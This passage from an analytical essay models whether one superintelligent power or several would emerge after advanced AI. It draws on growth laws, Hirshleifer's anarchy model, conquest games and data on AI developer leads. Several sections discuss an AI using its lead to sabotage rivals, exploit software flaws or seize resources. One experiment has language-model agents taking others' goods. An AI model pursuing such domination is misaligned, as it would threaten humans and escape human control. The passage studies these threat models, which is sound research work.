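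If weapons kept improving and the defender had to win a new contest every year at the odds in the model's second case, the constant 0.3 per cent annual risk of defeat would leave only about a 5 per cent chance that both powers remained after 1,000 years. The model therefore shows how a second power could survive its first danger, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a stable multipolar state.

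### Does a lead grow?

If nobody wins at the start, the leader may still pull away. A simple growth law shows when this happens. Let S be a system's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The number β describes the returns on improvement. When β is positive, growth in percentage terms slows as the system gets better. At zero, growth is exponential. When β is negative, each improvement makes the next come proportionally faster. For a system that starts at S₀, the solution is

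S(t) = (S₀^β + βt)^(1/β)

if β is not zero, and S₀e^t if it is. The table follows a leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| β | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 41.1 | 36 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 10 | 44,053 | 22,026 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 23.3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | About 19,800 | 11.1 | About 1,780 |
| −0.5 | 1.414 | Infinite | 11.7 | Infinite |

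With diminishing returns, the follower nearly catches up in relative terms, and with exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. A modest lead becomes overwhelming only with accelerating growth. In that case, the leader's capability becomes infinite at t = √2 (about 1.41), while the follower's is still near 12.

The lead measured in time, however, stays constant, because both systems grow by the same law and the follower reaches each level a fixed interval after the leader. That interval is 0.83 units when β is 0.5, 0.69 when β is 0 and 0.59 when β is −0.5. When growth accelerates, the leader can do far more with the same delay. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the lag stays fixed while the attack time may shrink.

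No machine can become infinitely capable, and a shared ceiling on capability makes the leader's advantage temporary. Suppose physics stops both systems at a capability of one million. With β at −0.5, the leader gets there at about t = 1.41 and the follower at about t = 2.00, after which they are equal. The leader has to use its advantage in the 0.59 time units between those points, before the follower catches up.

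### A simulation with one winner

*Godlike Causal Eventuality*, ninjahawk's self-published account of a set of computer simulations, makes the most confident recent claim that a lead must grow. It argues that wherever agents can improve themselves, one will inevitably dominate in the long run. The account has not been peer-reviewed.

The simulations use the growth law above, with β falling below zero once an agent's capability passes a threshold. They also assume that a more capable agent gets a larger share of resources, and that these resources speed its growth. Finally, agents that draw on the same resources compete as species do in ecology, where even a small difference in growth rates eventually drives out the slower-growing species.

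Crossing the threshold greatly increases an agent's lead. In one comparison, the stronger of two agents ends up 1.55 times as capable as the other if neither crosses it, and more than 19 million times as capable over the same period if one does. Newcomers soon have no realistic chance of catching up. At the moment the leader crosses, a challenger needs three times the leader's original capability to displace it, and about three units of time later it needs a million times. Before the threshold, the leader is much more vulnerable. It survives in 88 per cent of trials when newcomers arrive at a rate of one every four units of time, but in only 48 per cent when they arrive four times as often.

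ninjahawk found that one agent pulled far ahead of the other even when the two shared no resources. By t = 15, the leader was on average about 1,100 times as capable, because it crossed the threshold first. When they shared all their resources, it was about 265,000 times as capable. This niche result is the most relevant to lasting plurality, because one might expect agents with separate energy sources or territories to coexist, as species do when they eat different food.

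But that gap is measured at one moment. Another agent with its own resources and the same growth law will cross the threshold later, and if capability has a ceiling, the two will end up equal. ninjahawk concludes that a stable group of powers requires "structurally different growth ceilings", with one agent never able to reach accelerating growth. This seems backwards, since the gap would be widest if only one agent could accelerate. Coexistence would be easier if neither could, or if both eventually reached the same limit.

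A large ratio also does not mean that the stronger agent rules the weaker one. The agents in the simulation never attack each other, and when they share no resources, the stronger has no effect on the weaker. To become a singleton in Bostrom's sense, the stronger agent would have to enter the weaker one's territory and take control. Whether it could depends on the offence–defence balance, which the simulation leaves out.

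The result on coalitions has the same weakness. In one run, eight agents with a capability of 1 each pool their efforts against a single agent with 1.1. The coalition receives 88 per cent of the resources, but each member gets only 11 per cent, while the lone agent gets 12 and crosses the threshold first. The result could be different if the members gave their joint share to one member or used it to sabotage the leader. ninjahawk accepts that a full merger would work but counts the merged body as a new single agent, although two such bodies of equal size would still be two powers.

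### The case for several lasting powers

The opposing case starts from the speed of self-improvement. To turn a short lead into a decisive one, an AI must double its capability many times before the next one arrives. With a six-month lead, an AI that doubled every week could double 26 times and become 67 million times as capable, while one that doubled every four months would become less than three times as capable.

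Some reasons favour expecting the slower pace. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, and new chips, data centres and power stations take longer. Returns also appear to diminish, since each further reduction of the same size in a model's prediction error requires multiplying the computing power. A leader would then have to turn its intelligence into control just as quickly. Sabotaging a rival's computers might take days, but winning elections or buying up the chip market would probably take years, by which time the others would have capable AIs of their own.

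None of this is certain. Training times limit improvements that require a new model, but an AI might learn continuously or rewrite the software around its model, and both could be much quicker. An AI that runs its own research may also make progress faster than today's companies do.

If the first AI misses its chance to defeat the others, they can combine against it. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires, a larger empire gains land, science and soldiers faster than smaller ones. But it often fails to win against human opponents, because they see the danger and form an alliance that it cannot beat, even if it could beat any one of them alone.

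The analogy is much weaker evidence for peace. Long games of this kind tend to end with two evenly matched alliances fighting a war that neither can win, which is the other outcome in the two-outcome view. This is partly because players usually want only to win, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Two powers that want energy, materials or knowledge can both gain by dividing what is available, so they have less reason to keep fighting.

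### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant through trade and investment, without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores this possibility in a speculative essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay starts from the idea that AGI lets an economy turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth keeps accelerating. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

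Its model is the growth law above with β at −1. An economy that starts at Y₀ follows

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Take two blocs with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and choose k so that the larger one's output would become infinite in year 10. By year 9 the larger bloc has 86 per cent of world output, and shortly before year 10 it has more than 98 per cent.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers it plausible that one country could reach that share. It estimates that Britain's rise in the industrial revolution was eightfold, and a similar rise would take the United States to about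 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient either. Making chips requires machines and skills from many places, so a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a time. But a leader whose economy would soon double every year could accept that loss, separate gradually, or negotiate better terms from a strong position.

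Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their AI abroad. For example, an American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, and the factory and the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Forethought thinks such a block is most likely if an alliance extends today's export controls on AI chips to keep its rivals behind, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to enforce its will.

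A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doubts that technology would keep spreading. Once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets, and there will be no job for a human spy to take. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a fair reply about espionage, but foreign buyers could still learn from products such as robots by taking them apart.

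An alliance that leaves others behind may itself split. If 51 people out of 100 equals can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this have a reason not to form the alliance. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or credible promises might hold an alliance together, and that a national government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

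Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because its growth stops when it reaches the limits of technology and the others can then catch up. It could avoid this by claiming resources while it is still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would make its temporary lead permanent. Whether it could take a share larger than its share of world output depends on how much of an advantage there is in reaching resources in space first.

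Forethought considers it unlikely but possible that a single company could do the same. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and bought $1 trillion worth of machines that could build copies of themselves. If the stock doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world's physical capital. The essay first estimated a doubling time of about a year, but a later note in the essay describes faster doubling as more plausible.

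All these calculations leave out the use of force, as Forethought acknowledges. Rivals that saw themselves falling behind might attack while they still could. If they had a secure means of retaliation, even a country with 99 per cent of world output might be unable to rule them.

### The gaps between developers today

Today's AI companies offer some evidence of how long a lead the first superintelligence would have. Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many tests of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

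The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. Models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI found that this gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, at which rate 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four, so the size of a lead depends partly on how it is measured.

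People who compare the models' answers side by side see little difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on their votes for the better answer, on a scale borrowed from chess. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. By the standard chess formula, Anthropic's model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons with OpenAI's and 61 per cent with DeepSeek's.

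If growth accelerates, two systems with close ratings today can be far apart shortly before the second catches up, so the delay in months matters more than the difference in points. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a three-month lead is ample for an attack that takes a week. If the attack takes a year, only the 14-month gap, of these gaps, would let the leader win against a quick defence. The published figures cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, so a company that kept its best system to itself could be further ahead than they show.

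## Hirshleifer's model of stable anarchy

Suppose several powers survive the first contest and none outgrows the rest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer built the classic model of whether they can then coexist with no authority above them. In *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009), a chapter first published as a journal article in 1995, he counts nations struggling for the world's resources as an anarchy, along with Chicago gangs under Prohibition and elephant seals fighting over mates. "Anarchy is not chaos," he writes. It can be a stable system, but only in some environments.

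Hirshleifer's model covers anarchy, in which competitors hold and defend resources, but not what he calls "amorphy", in which they use up resources on the move. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy, and the fastest colonists in Hanson's race for the stars more or less do too.

### The two-power equilibrium

Two powers share a fixed stock of resources R, such as land or energy. Power 1 holds R₁ and power 2 holds R₂. Each spends a fraction f of its holdings on fighting and the rest on production, which gives it an income. Fighting then decides who holds what in the next round, according to the ratio form of the contest success function:

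new R₁/R₂ = (f₁R₁ / f₂R₂)^m

Resources appear on both sides of this equation because whatever a power wins in one round helps it to fight in the next. When the division stops changing, the old and new ratios are equal, and solving for them gives

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^M, where M = m/(1 − m)

Feedback makes the long-run contest more lopsided than a single round. If one power devotes twice as large a share to fighting as the other, it ends up with twice the other's resources when m is 0.5 and 512 times as much when m is 0.9.

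Each power now picks the fraction that gives it the highest long-run income, taking its rival's choice as fixed. If p is power 1's share of all resources, its income is (1 − f₁)pR. Raising f₁ by 1 per cent of its current value lowers production per unit of resources by f₁/(1 − f₁) per cent and raises the share p by M(1 − p) per cent. Power 1 stops where the loss equals the gain:

f₁/(1 − f₁) = M(1 − p)

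Two identical powers hold half each, so p is one half, and the equation gives

f = m/(2 − m)

With R at 100 and m at 0.2, each power spends 11 per cent of its resources on fighting and has an income of 44. With m at 0.9, each spends 82 per cent and has an income of 9. Neither gets more than half the resources in either case, so neither gains from the extra fighting, which each does only because the other does.

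With N identical powers, the fraction becomes m(N − 1)/(N − m), which rises with N. A power with more rivals holds a smaller share, so it has more to win.

| Decisiveness m | Spent on fighting, 2 powers | Income of each | Spent on fighting, 10 powers | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 44.4 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 | 47% | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 | 89% | 1.1 |

In this model, a power that moves first does worse than its rival. When m is two-thirds, two powers that choose at the same time each devote half their resources to fighting and have an income of 25. If one publicly commits itself first, its best choice is to arm less, because the other will then arm less too. The leader devotes 41 per cent to fighting and has an income of 25.7, while the follower devotes 47 per cent and has an income of 30, so both gain from the leader's restraint. Moving first here means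 making a public, binding decision about armaments, which is very different from the surprise attack in the Lag-Attack-Defence model.

### When anarchy breaks down

For anarchy to last, m must be below 1 and every power's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive.

The first condition follows from the feedback. If both powers spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m. When m is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 after one round and 1.4 to 1 after two, and eventually disappears. When m is 1.5, a lead of 1 per cent grows to 78 to 1 in fifteen rounds. So a power recovers from a setback if m is below 1, but one side ends up with everything if m is above 1.

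The second condition can fail even when m is low. Suppose that a power needs an income of 10 to survive. With R at 100 and m at 0.5, five powers get 11.1 each, but six would get only 9.1, so one of them could not survive. With m at 0.9, even two powers would get less than 10 each. The last survivor would then rule without having conquered anyone, because the rivalry left the other with too little income to survive. A larger stock of resources makes this condition easier to meet, and an AI that needs only enough energy to run its computers may have a very low minimum income.

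The sharp threshold at m = 1 depends on each power acting as a single agent. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, modelled powers as groups with a collective-action problem, in which members are tempted to leave the fighting to others. Contrary to Hirshleifer, he found that a mix of fighting and production stays stable even with m above 1 and strict income requirements. The mix gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises, and fewer groups can coexist. This is reassuring about human states, whose citizens often prefer that somebody else do the fighting. But a power made of a million copies of one AI with one goal would have little free-riding, so Hirshleifer's threshold would probably describe it better.

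### Peace, or a war that never ends?

If m stays below 1, the model refutes the argument that rivalry must eventually leave a single winner. It does not yet refute the two-outcome view, because defenders of that view can say that powers that always spend a third of their resources on fighting are in a perpetual war.

Hirshleifer defines anarchy as an arrangement in which contenders "struggle to conquer and defend durable resources", free of effective regulation by higher authorities or social pressures. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected that this leaves out peaceful anarchy and so allows only two kinds of order, violent conflict and rule by a superior authority. That is nearly the view that only perpetual war or a singleton can follow the singularity. Hirshleifer agreed that all sides could gain from a peaceful settlement, but thought that nobody could enforce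 one under anarchy. Dowd replied that the losses from fighting give the parties a reason to enforce it themselves. They can appoint an arbitrator and post bonds in advance, or refuse to deal with anyone who ignores a ruling.

Dowd's main example is the Law Merchant, the commercial law that traders in medieval Europe developed and applied in their own courts. When John of Homing sold a load of herring that turned out to contain sticklebacks and rotten fish, he paid the difference because his fellow merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him. Dowd's other example is the American West of the late nineteenth century, where private agencies protected property and found arbitration cheaper than warfare.

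These cases show that people can settle many disputes without calling in the state. They are weaker evidence about powers with no government above them, since the merchants lived under kings and town governments, and the settlers lived in the United States. Ostracism also only works on someone who needs the others. John needed people to buy his herring, but a self-sufficient superintelligence might not need to trade.

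Enforcement also has to be funded. In a model by Boyce and Bruner (2009), protecting property rights is a public good, and self-interested players contribute nothing to it. A king who taxes them can end the conflict completely, but he is tempted to keep the surplus. The players therefore have a reason to seek a social contract that leaves power in their own hands. Dowd's arbitrators would need such a contract to support them.

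A simpler answer to defenders of the two-outcome view is that "fighting effort" need not mean fighting. Two powers could compare arsenals, work out what each would get from a war, and divide the resources that way without fighting. The arithmetic and the spending on arms would be the same. *Theorizing about conflict* (Hirshleifer, 1995) presents one model with fighting and another of armed peace. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) includes a contest in a model of negotiation, so that arming changes what each side can expect if the talks fail. It shows that the rule for dividing the prize has real economic effects.

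Hirshleifer's equations therefore fit both an armed peace and a permanent low-level war. Telling which would occur requires a model in which attacking is a separate decision. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. The worst case lies in between, where states need heavy armaments to keep the peace and the wars that do occur are large. So a multipolar peace can exist in a formal model, but a world that drifts from strong defence towards strong offence may pass through the worst case on the way.

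### Anarchy in the laboratory

Powell and Wilson (2008) point out in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* that history offers little evidence about how people behave without government. They therefore created a "state of nature" in the laboratory, meaning life without a sovereign, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought would be a war of all against all. They measured how efficiently their subjects used what they had, and investigated the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that people in this position would unanimously agree to a contract against theft.

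Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested whether people can escape conflict under anarchy by forming groups. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people without a state would form protective associations, and that one of these would grow into something like a state. Smith and colleagues gave each participant a commodity to use for earning money, plundering others or guarding against plunder. Participants could form groups and pool their resources in the main treatment but not in the baseline. Groups did not increase cooperation, and may have made conflict worse. This result is evidence against the hope that alliances alone will pacify an anarchy, but it also doesn't support the idea that anarchy smoothly produces a ruler.

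Violence also depends on what there is to seize. In another laboratory study, *Competition or Collusion*, rival elites lived off a population of peasants. Greater access to the peasants greatly increased violence among the elites, while limited access led the elites to take much more tribute from the peasants. Peace among the strong can therefore be bad for the weak, including humans if they are ever in the peasants' position.

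In one experiment, AI agents did come to accept a sovereign, as Hobbes would have predicted. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, placed language-model agents in a small simulated world with food and land. Each day an agent could farm, trade or try to take what another had, and its main motive was to survive.

This is suggestive at most. Language models learn from human writing, including Hobbes and commentary on him, so the agents may have been reproducing his argument. The experiment also gave them his starting point, a struggle to survive. The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of 2026. A better test would use current models and vary how decisive fighting is, to see whether agents still submit to a ruler when a weak agent can defend itself with few resources.

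### The model against the six conditions

Hirshleifer models anarchy as a system with no common authority, and he derives its stability rather than assuming it. Weak powers also survive. With m at 0.5, a power that puts only a hundredth as much effort into fighting as its rival still keeps 9 per cent of the resources after that round, and can then recover.

In the model, the balance survives mistakes and evenly shared growth, since the fraction spent on fighting does not depend on the size of R. New entrants are a greater threat, because each one lowers everybody's income. A technological lead is a greater threat still. If one power's weapons become ten times as effective as the other's and m is 0.5, the stronger power ends up with 79 per cent of the resources, and the weaker one survives by spending 44 per cent of its holdings on defence. If m is 0.9, the stronger power gets 98 per cent,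 and the other has almost no income left. So even with m below 1, a single invention can ruin the balance.

The model leaves out the danger of a first strike. It treats all fighting efforts as simultaneous, so nobody can destroy the other side's weapons before they are used. In equilibrium no power gains by changing how much it devotes to fighting, but it might still gain by timing an attack well.

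The model also does not guarantee that m will stay constant. If m rises enough to make fighting decisive for a few rounds, even a long-lasting balance ends, and a power that has lost everything does not return when m falls again. (Models of many states treat this kind of permanent conquest directly.) Even a small but steady chance of such a period would eventually end the balance.

### What would set decisiveness among superintelligences?

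Decisiveness depends on how easily an advantage turns into total victory. It was low on the Western Front in the First World War, where trenches and machine guns often limited an army with far more men and shells to gains of a few miles. Hidden backups and widely scattered factories would similarly lower decisiveness among superintelligent powers. A single software flaw shared by all of a rival's machines would raise it, since whoever found the flaw first could take everything.

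Hirshleifer's model also assumes that captured resources are as useful to the victor as those it already had. This is often false of human conquests, because the inhabitants resist. The assumption may be more accurate for a captured data centre, which could be running the victor's programs within an hour. If so, the feedback that makes anarchy fragile would be stronger between AIs than it has been between states.

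In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

This can happen in the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws if the attacker and the defender are now equally likely to find any given flaw. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

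| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

This result concerns the offence–defence balance between sides that invest equally, whereas decisiveness concerns how much an advantage helps. The two are connected. If the defender finds 99.9 per cent of the flaws, even an attacker who finds all of them succeeds only 9.5 per cent of the time, because there is usually nothing left to exploit. If the defender finds only half, an attacker who finds 10 per cent of the flaws instead of 1 per cent raises his chance of success from 39 to 99 per cent. Heavy investment in defence can therefore make a rival's superiority nearly useless, as stable anarchy requires.

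*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may help us understand AI that essentially scales up existing capabilities. Searching for software flaws is a good example. But superintelligent powers may also invent kinds of attack that nobody has thought to defend against, and investment in each of these would start at the low end, where more investment helps the attacker. The balance would then last only if defenders caught up with every new weapon before anyone had used it to win outright.

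## Conquest and hegemony in models of many states

Unlike a conquered state, a power that loses a round in Hirshleifer's model keeps some of its resources and can recover. Several economists have modelled worlds in which states can conquer one another, and the most common result is hegemony, in which one power controls all or nearly all resources. A hegemony that lasts and covers everything within reach is a singleton. The models also show what could stop conquest before only one state is left.

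### The conquest game

Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, model kingdoms joined by a network of borders. Each kingdom has a ruler and a stock of resources. In each round, a ruler is picked at random and can stay at peace or attack neighbours one after another with all his resources. The winner of a war takes all the loser's resources and borders, and the loser leaves the game. If the ruler chooses peace, another gets the same choice, and the game ends when every survivor chooses peace. Rulers think ahead and want as many resources as they can get.

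Whether a war pays depends on its decisiveness, m. A ruler with resources x who attacks a neighbour with y ends up with x + y if he wins and with nothing if he loses. On average he expects p(x + y), where p is his chance of winning, and he gains if this exceeds x. Take two kingdoms with 60 and 40:

| Decisiveness m | Richer side's chance of winning | Richer side expects | Poorer side expects | Who gains from war | Loss that removes the gain |
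|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.2 | 30.8 | The richer | 13.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 40 | Neither | Any loss keeps the peace |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 55.1 | 44.9 | The poorer | 11.0% |

The last column gives the share of the two kingdoms' combined resources that a war must destroy before it stops being worthwhile. When m is 2, a loss of 13.3 per cent reduces the richer ruler's expected resources from 69.2 to the 60 he already has.

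Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence on how decisive real wars are, but they cite the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, who held that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost. In the formula, an army with that advantage wins 80 per cent of the time when m is 2 and 94 per cent when m is 4, so Clausewitz's claim implies that m is well above 1.

### Why everyone attacks

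If m is above 1 and at least three kingdoms remain, every ruler attacks at the first opportunity, even the poorest. The proof starts with the richest ruler. If he fights all the others one after another, he gains on average from each war because he is always stronger than his opponent. He also does better by attacking now than by waiting, since two weak rivals are easier to beat one at a time than after one has absorbed the other. The other rulers know that he will attack and that waiting would only leave them facing a larger enemy, so they attack too.

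Suppose that m is 2 and three kingdoms hold 20, 30 and 50. If the poorest ruler attacks the kingdom with 30 and then the one with 50, he has a 15 per cent chance of winning both wars, so he expects to end up with about 15, which is less than the 20 he has. He attacks anyway because peace is not available, and if he waits until one rival has conquered the other, he will face an enemy with 80 and have only a 6 per cent chance of winning.

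In a 2019 version of the paper, Dziubiński and colleagues describe a world of many small kingdoms as one of "incessant fighting". But the fighting ends when only one ruler is left, which takes at most n − 1 rounds for n kingdoms. Under these assumptions war is not perpetual, and the model supports the inevitability view.

Growth is slow and uncertain at first and then speeds up. Most would-be conquerors fail early, but one who wins the first few wars will probably win the rest. Suppose ten kingdoms have 10 each, and let m be 2 again. A ruler has a 50 per cent chance of winning his first war. If he wins, he has 20 and beats the next neighbour 80 per cent of the time. With 30 he wins 90 per cent of the time, with 50 he wins 96 per cent, and with 90 he wins 99 per cent. His chance of winning all nine wars is 30 per cent, so on average he ends up with 30, having started with 10.

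This incentive depends on how rulers value resources. If a ruler values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, 60 units are worth 7.7 to him and 100 are worth 10. A 69.2 per cent chance of 100 is worth 6.9, so the richer ruler in the first example does not attack. Dziubiński and colleagues note that risk aversion works like a cost of war.

### How borders limit an empire

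An empire can expand only across its borders. If a chain of borders connects every kingdom to every other, one ruler eventually conquers them all, however few borders there are. If the network has two unconnected parts, each ends up with its own hegemon. A border here means any kind of access, so a ship or missile that can reach a distant country creates a border with it. By that definition, the Earth has been one connected network for centuries.

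The layout of a connected network affects who wins. Dziubiński and colleagues call a ruler strong if he can attack all the others in some order and be richer than his opponent each time. In a chain of kingdoms with resources of 6, 4, 9 and 18, the ruler with 6 is strong. If he keeps winning, he can attack the 4 with 6, the 9 with 10, and the 18 with 19. A ruler with 9 whose only neighbour has 10 is weak, however many poor kingdoms lie beyond that neighbour. As m grows large, a weak ruler's chance of becoming the hegemon falls to zero.

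The rules favour the attacker in one respect, because the other rulers must wait while he completes his whole sequence of attacks. Dziubiński and colleagues tested a variant in which a ruler fights one war and then the next ruler to move is picked at random. They proved that hegemony still follows if there is exactly one strong ruler. For several strong rulers, they computed the outcomes of about 200,000 random examples, with m between 2 and 32, and all ended in hegemony.

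### Peace when war is less decisive

When m is below 1, the poorer side gains from a war, so a ruler would rather let two rivals fight and then attack the larger kingdom that results. With at least four kingdoms, this can produce a lasting peace because rulers fear escalation. A poor ruler might gain from a single war, but that war would leave a larger kingdom that others want to seize, and he could be drawn into fighting until only one ruler remained. If he expects to lose more in the later wars than he gains in the first, he keeps the peace.

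This peace needs kingdoms of similar size. Dziubiński and colleagues drew the resources of ten kingdoms at random and found that peace was more common when they drew from a narrow range. If one kingdom is rich enough, the others attack it, and the fighting continues until one ruler has everything. Suppose m is 0.5, one power holds 99 units and another holds 1. The small power has a 9 per cent chance of winning all 100 units, so it expects 9 units from a war in which it risks only 1. War would have to destroy 89 per cent of all resources to deter it. A power that has outgrown the rest of the world could therefore be in more danger of attack than if it had stayed equal to the others.

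Hirshleifer's anarchy is stable only if m is below 1. A low m also helps stability in the conquest game, but less, because a single war can eliminate a ruler. In a variant in the 2019 version, rulers capture each other's territory gradually, and Dziubiński and colleagues found that hegemony still follows whether m is above or below 1. A ruler who has gained some land is harder to eliminate, which encourages him to keep fighting.

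### War costs and buffer states

The 2020 revision adds losses in war. If each war destroys a fraction δ of the two sides' combined resources, the attacker expects to have (1 − δ)p(x + y) afterward. The earlier results still hold when δ is small enough, but peace is perpetual when it is large enough. If δ exceeds one half, a ruler cannot profit from a war against a poorer one, even if he is certain to win.

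In between, a ruler attacks only middling victims, because very poor ones are not worth the damage and nearly equal ones are too likely to win. When m is 2 and war destroys 10 per cent, a ruler with 60 units of resources attacks neighbours who have between about 8 and 46. His best target has about 41 per cent of his own resources, and if war destroys more than 17.2 per cent, he loses resources on average even by attacking that target.

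This makes buffer states possible. For example, nobody attacks when three kingdoms in a row have resources of 10, 1 and 9, m is 16 and the loss is 20 per cent. If the outer two shared a border, the ruler with 10 would attack the one with 9, because he would win 84 per cent of the time and expect to end with 12.8. With the small kingdom in the way, he has to conquer it first, which leaves him with 8.8, less than his next opponent has. Dziubiński and colleagues calculate that the peace fails once the middle kingdom has more than 1.79, because the ruler with 10 then loses little enough in conquering it to make the march worthwhile.

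High losses do not always make peace more likely. When m is below 1, rulers may avoid starting a war because they fear it will set off many others. If losses are high enough to prevent those later wars, the first becomes safer to start.

The revision also allows defensive alliances, in which rulers pool their resources when someone threatens to attack. If m is very high and anyone may join, only a ruler with more than half of all resources can conquer the rest. If allies must border one another, a smaller share can be enough. Suppose there are nine kingdoms in a row, and the middle one has 5 units of resources while each of the others has 1. The middle ruler has less than 40 per cent of the total, but the four kingdoms on each side have 4 units between them and cannot ally with those on the other side, so he can conquer one side and then the other. These results assume that allies keep their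 promises.

An earlier version, from January 2017, applies the model to nuclear weapons. Dziubiński and colleagues suggest that such weapons make army size matter less (lowering m) and make war more destructive (raising δ). For powers of similar size, both changes favour peace. In the example with 60 and 40, a nuclear war would easily destroy more than the 11 per cent needed to deter the poorer side.

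### Outcomes that last longest

In the conquest game, a ruler who has lost everything never returns, so hegemony is an absorbing state by assumption. Evolutionary models drop this assumption. States rise and fall partly by luck, and a conquered people can rebel. No condition lasts forever, so the important result is the share of time the world spends in each.

Suppose that the world is always in either a hegemony or a balance of power. The hegemony falls only if three rare events coincide, for example a mutiny, a bad harvest and a brilliant rebel general. The balance ends after only one rare event. If each event has a probability of 1 per cent in any period and they are independent, the hegemony has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a given period and the balance has one in a hundred. The long-run share of time spent in hegemony is then

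0.01/(0.01 + 0.000001) = 99.99%

If each event has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the share rises to 99.9999 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as the events become rarer, so hegemony is stochastically stable. Even so, a hegemony in the first case falls after a million periods on average, and a new one forms about a hundred periods later.

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, use this method to study what happens when societies compete for land. Their simplest model has two societies, and at most one unit of land changes hands in each period. There are also outsiders, who live safely behind mountains or sea and disturb both societies equally. Let A be the outsiders' power. A society's safety depends on the ratio

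F = (A + its own power)/(A + its rival's power)

If F is below a threshold T, the society has an ordinary chance of losing a unit of land. Above T, that chance is multiplied by ε^(F − T), where ε is a small number.

Suppose there are ten units of land, each giving its owner a power of 10, with T = 4 and ε = 0.01. A hegemon then has a power of 100 and its landless rival has none. If the outsiders' power, A, is 20, the hegemon's ratio is 120/20 = 6. This is 2 above the threshold, so its chance of losing land is one ten-thousandth of the ordinary chance, and the world spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time in hegemony. If A is 50, the ratio is only 3, and the hegemon is no safer than anyone else. The hegemon loses its extra safety when A reaches its own power divided by T − 1, which is 33.3 in this example.

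Weak outsiders therefore produce hegemony, and Levine and Modica prove that this also holds with many societies and under more general assumptions. In the two-society model, when outsiders are above the critical strength, territory keeps changing hands, so all divisions of the land are equally common in the long run. That model therefore has only two long-run patterns, hegemony and an endless struggle for land, which is close to the two-outcome view.

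The theory has some support from history. By Levine and Modica's count, one state dominated China for 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, and the shares for ancient Egypt and Persia are 87 and 84 per cent. Post-Roman Europe and India had no lasting hegemon, and both had substantial outsiders. England had about 8 per cent of continental Europe's population, and Central Asia had about 5 per cent of India's, whereas Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's. The evidence covers only a handful of regions, and Levine and Modica chose the boundaries and dates themselves, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

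The hegemonies that last longest are not the best to live under, because competition for land favours institutions that give the state the most power, and in the model these bring higher taxes and lower welfare than people would choose. This is a reason to expect that a singleton that arose by conquest would be harsh.

### Peace kept by outsiders

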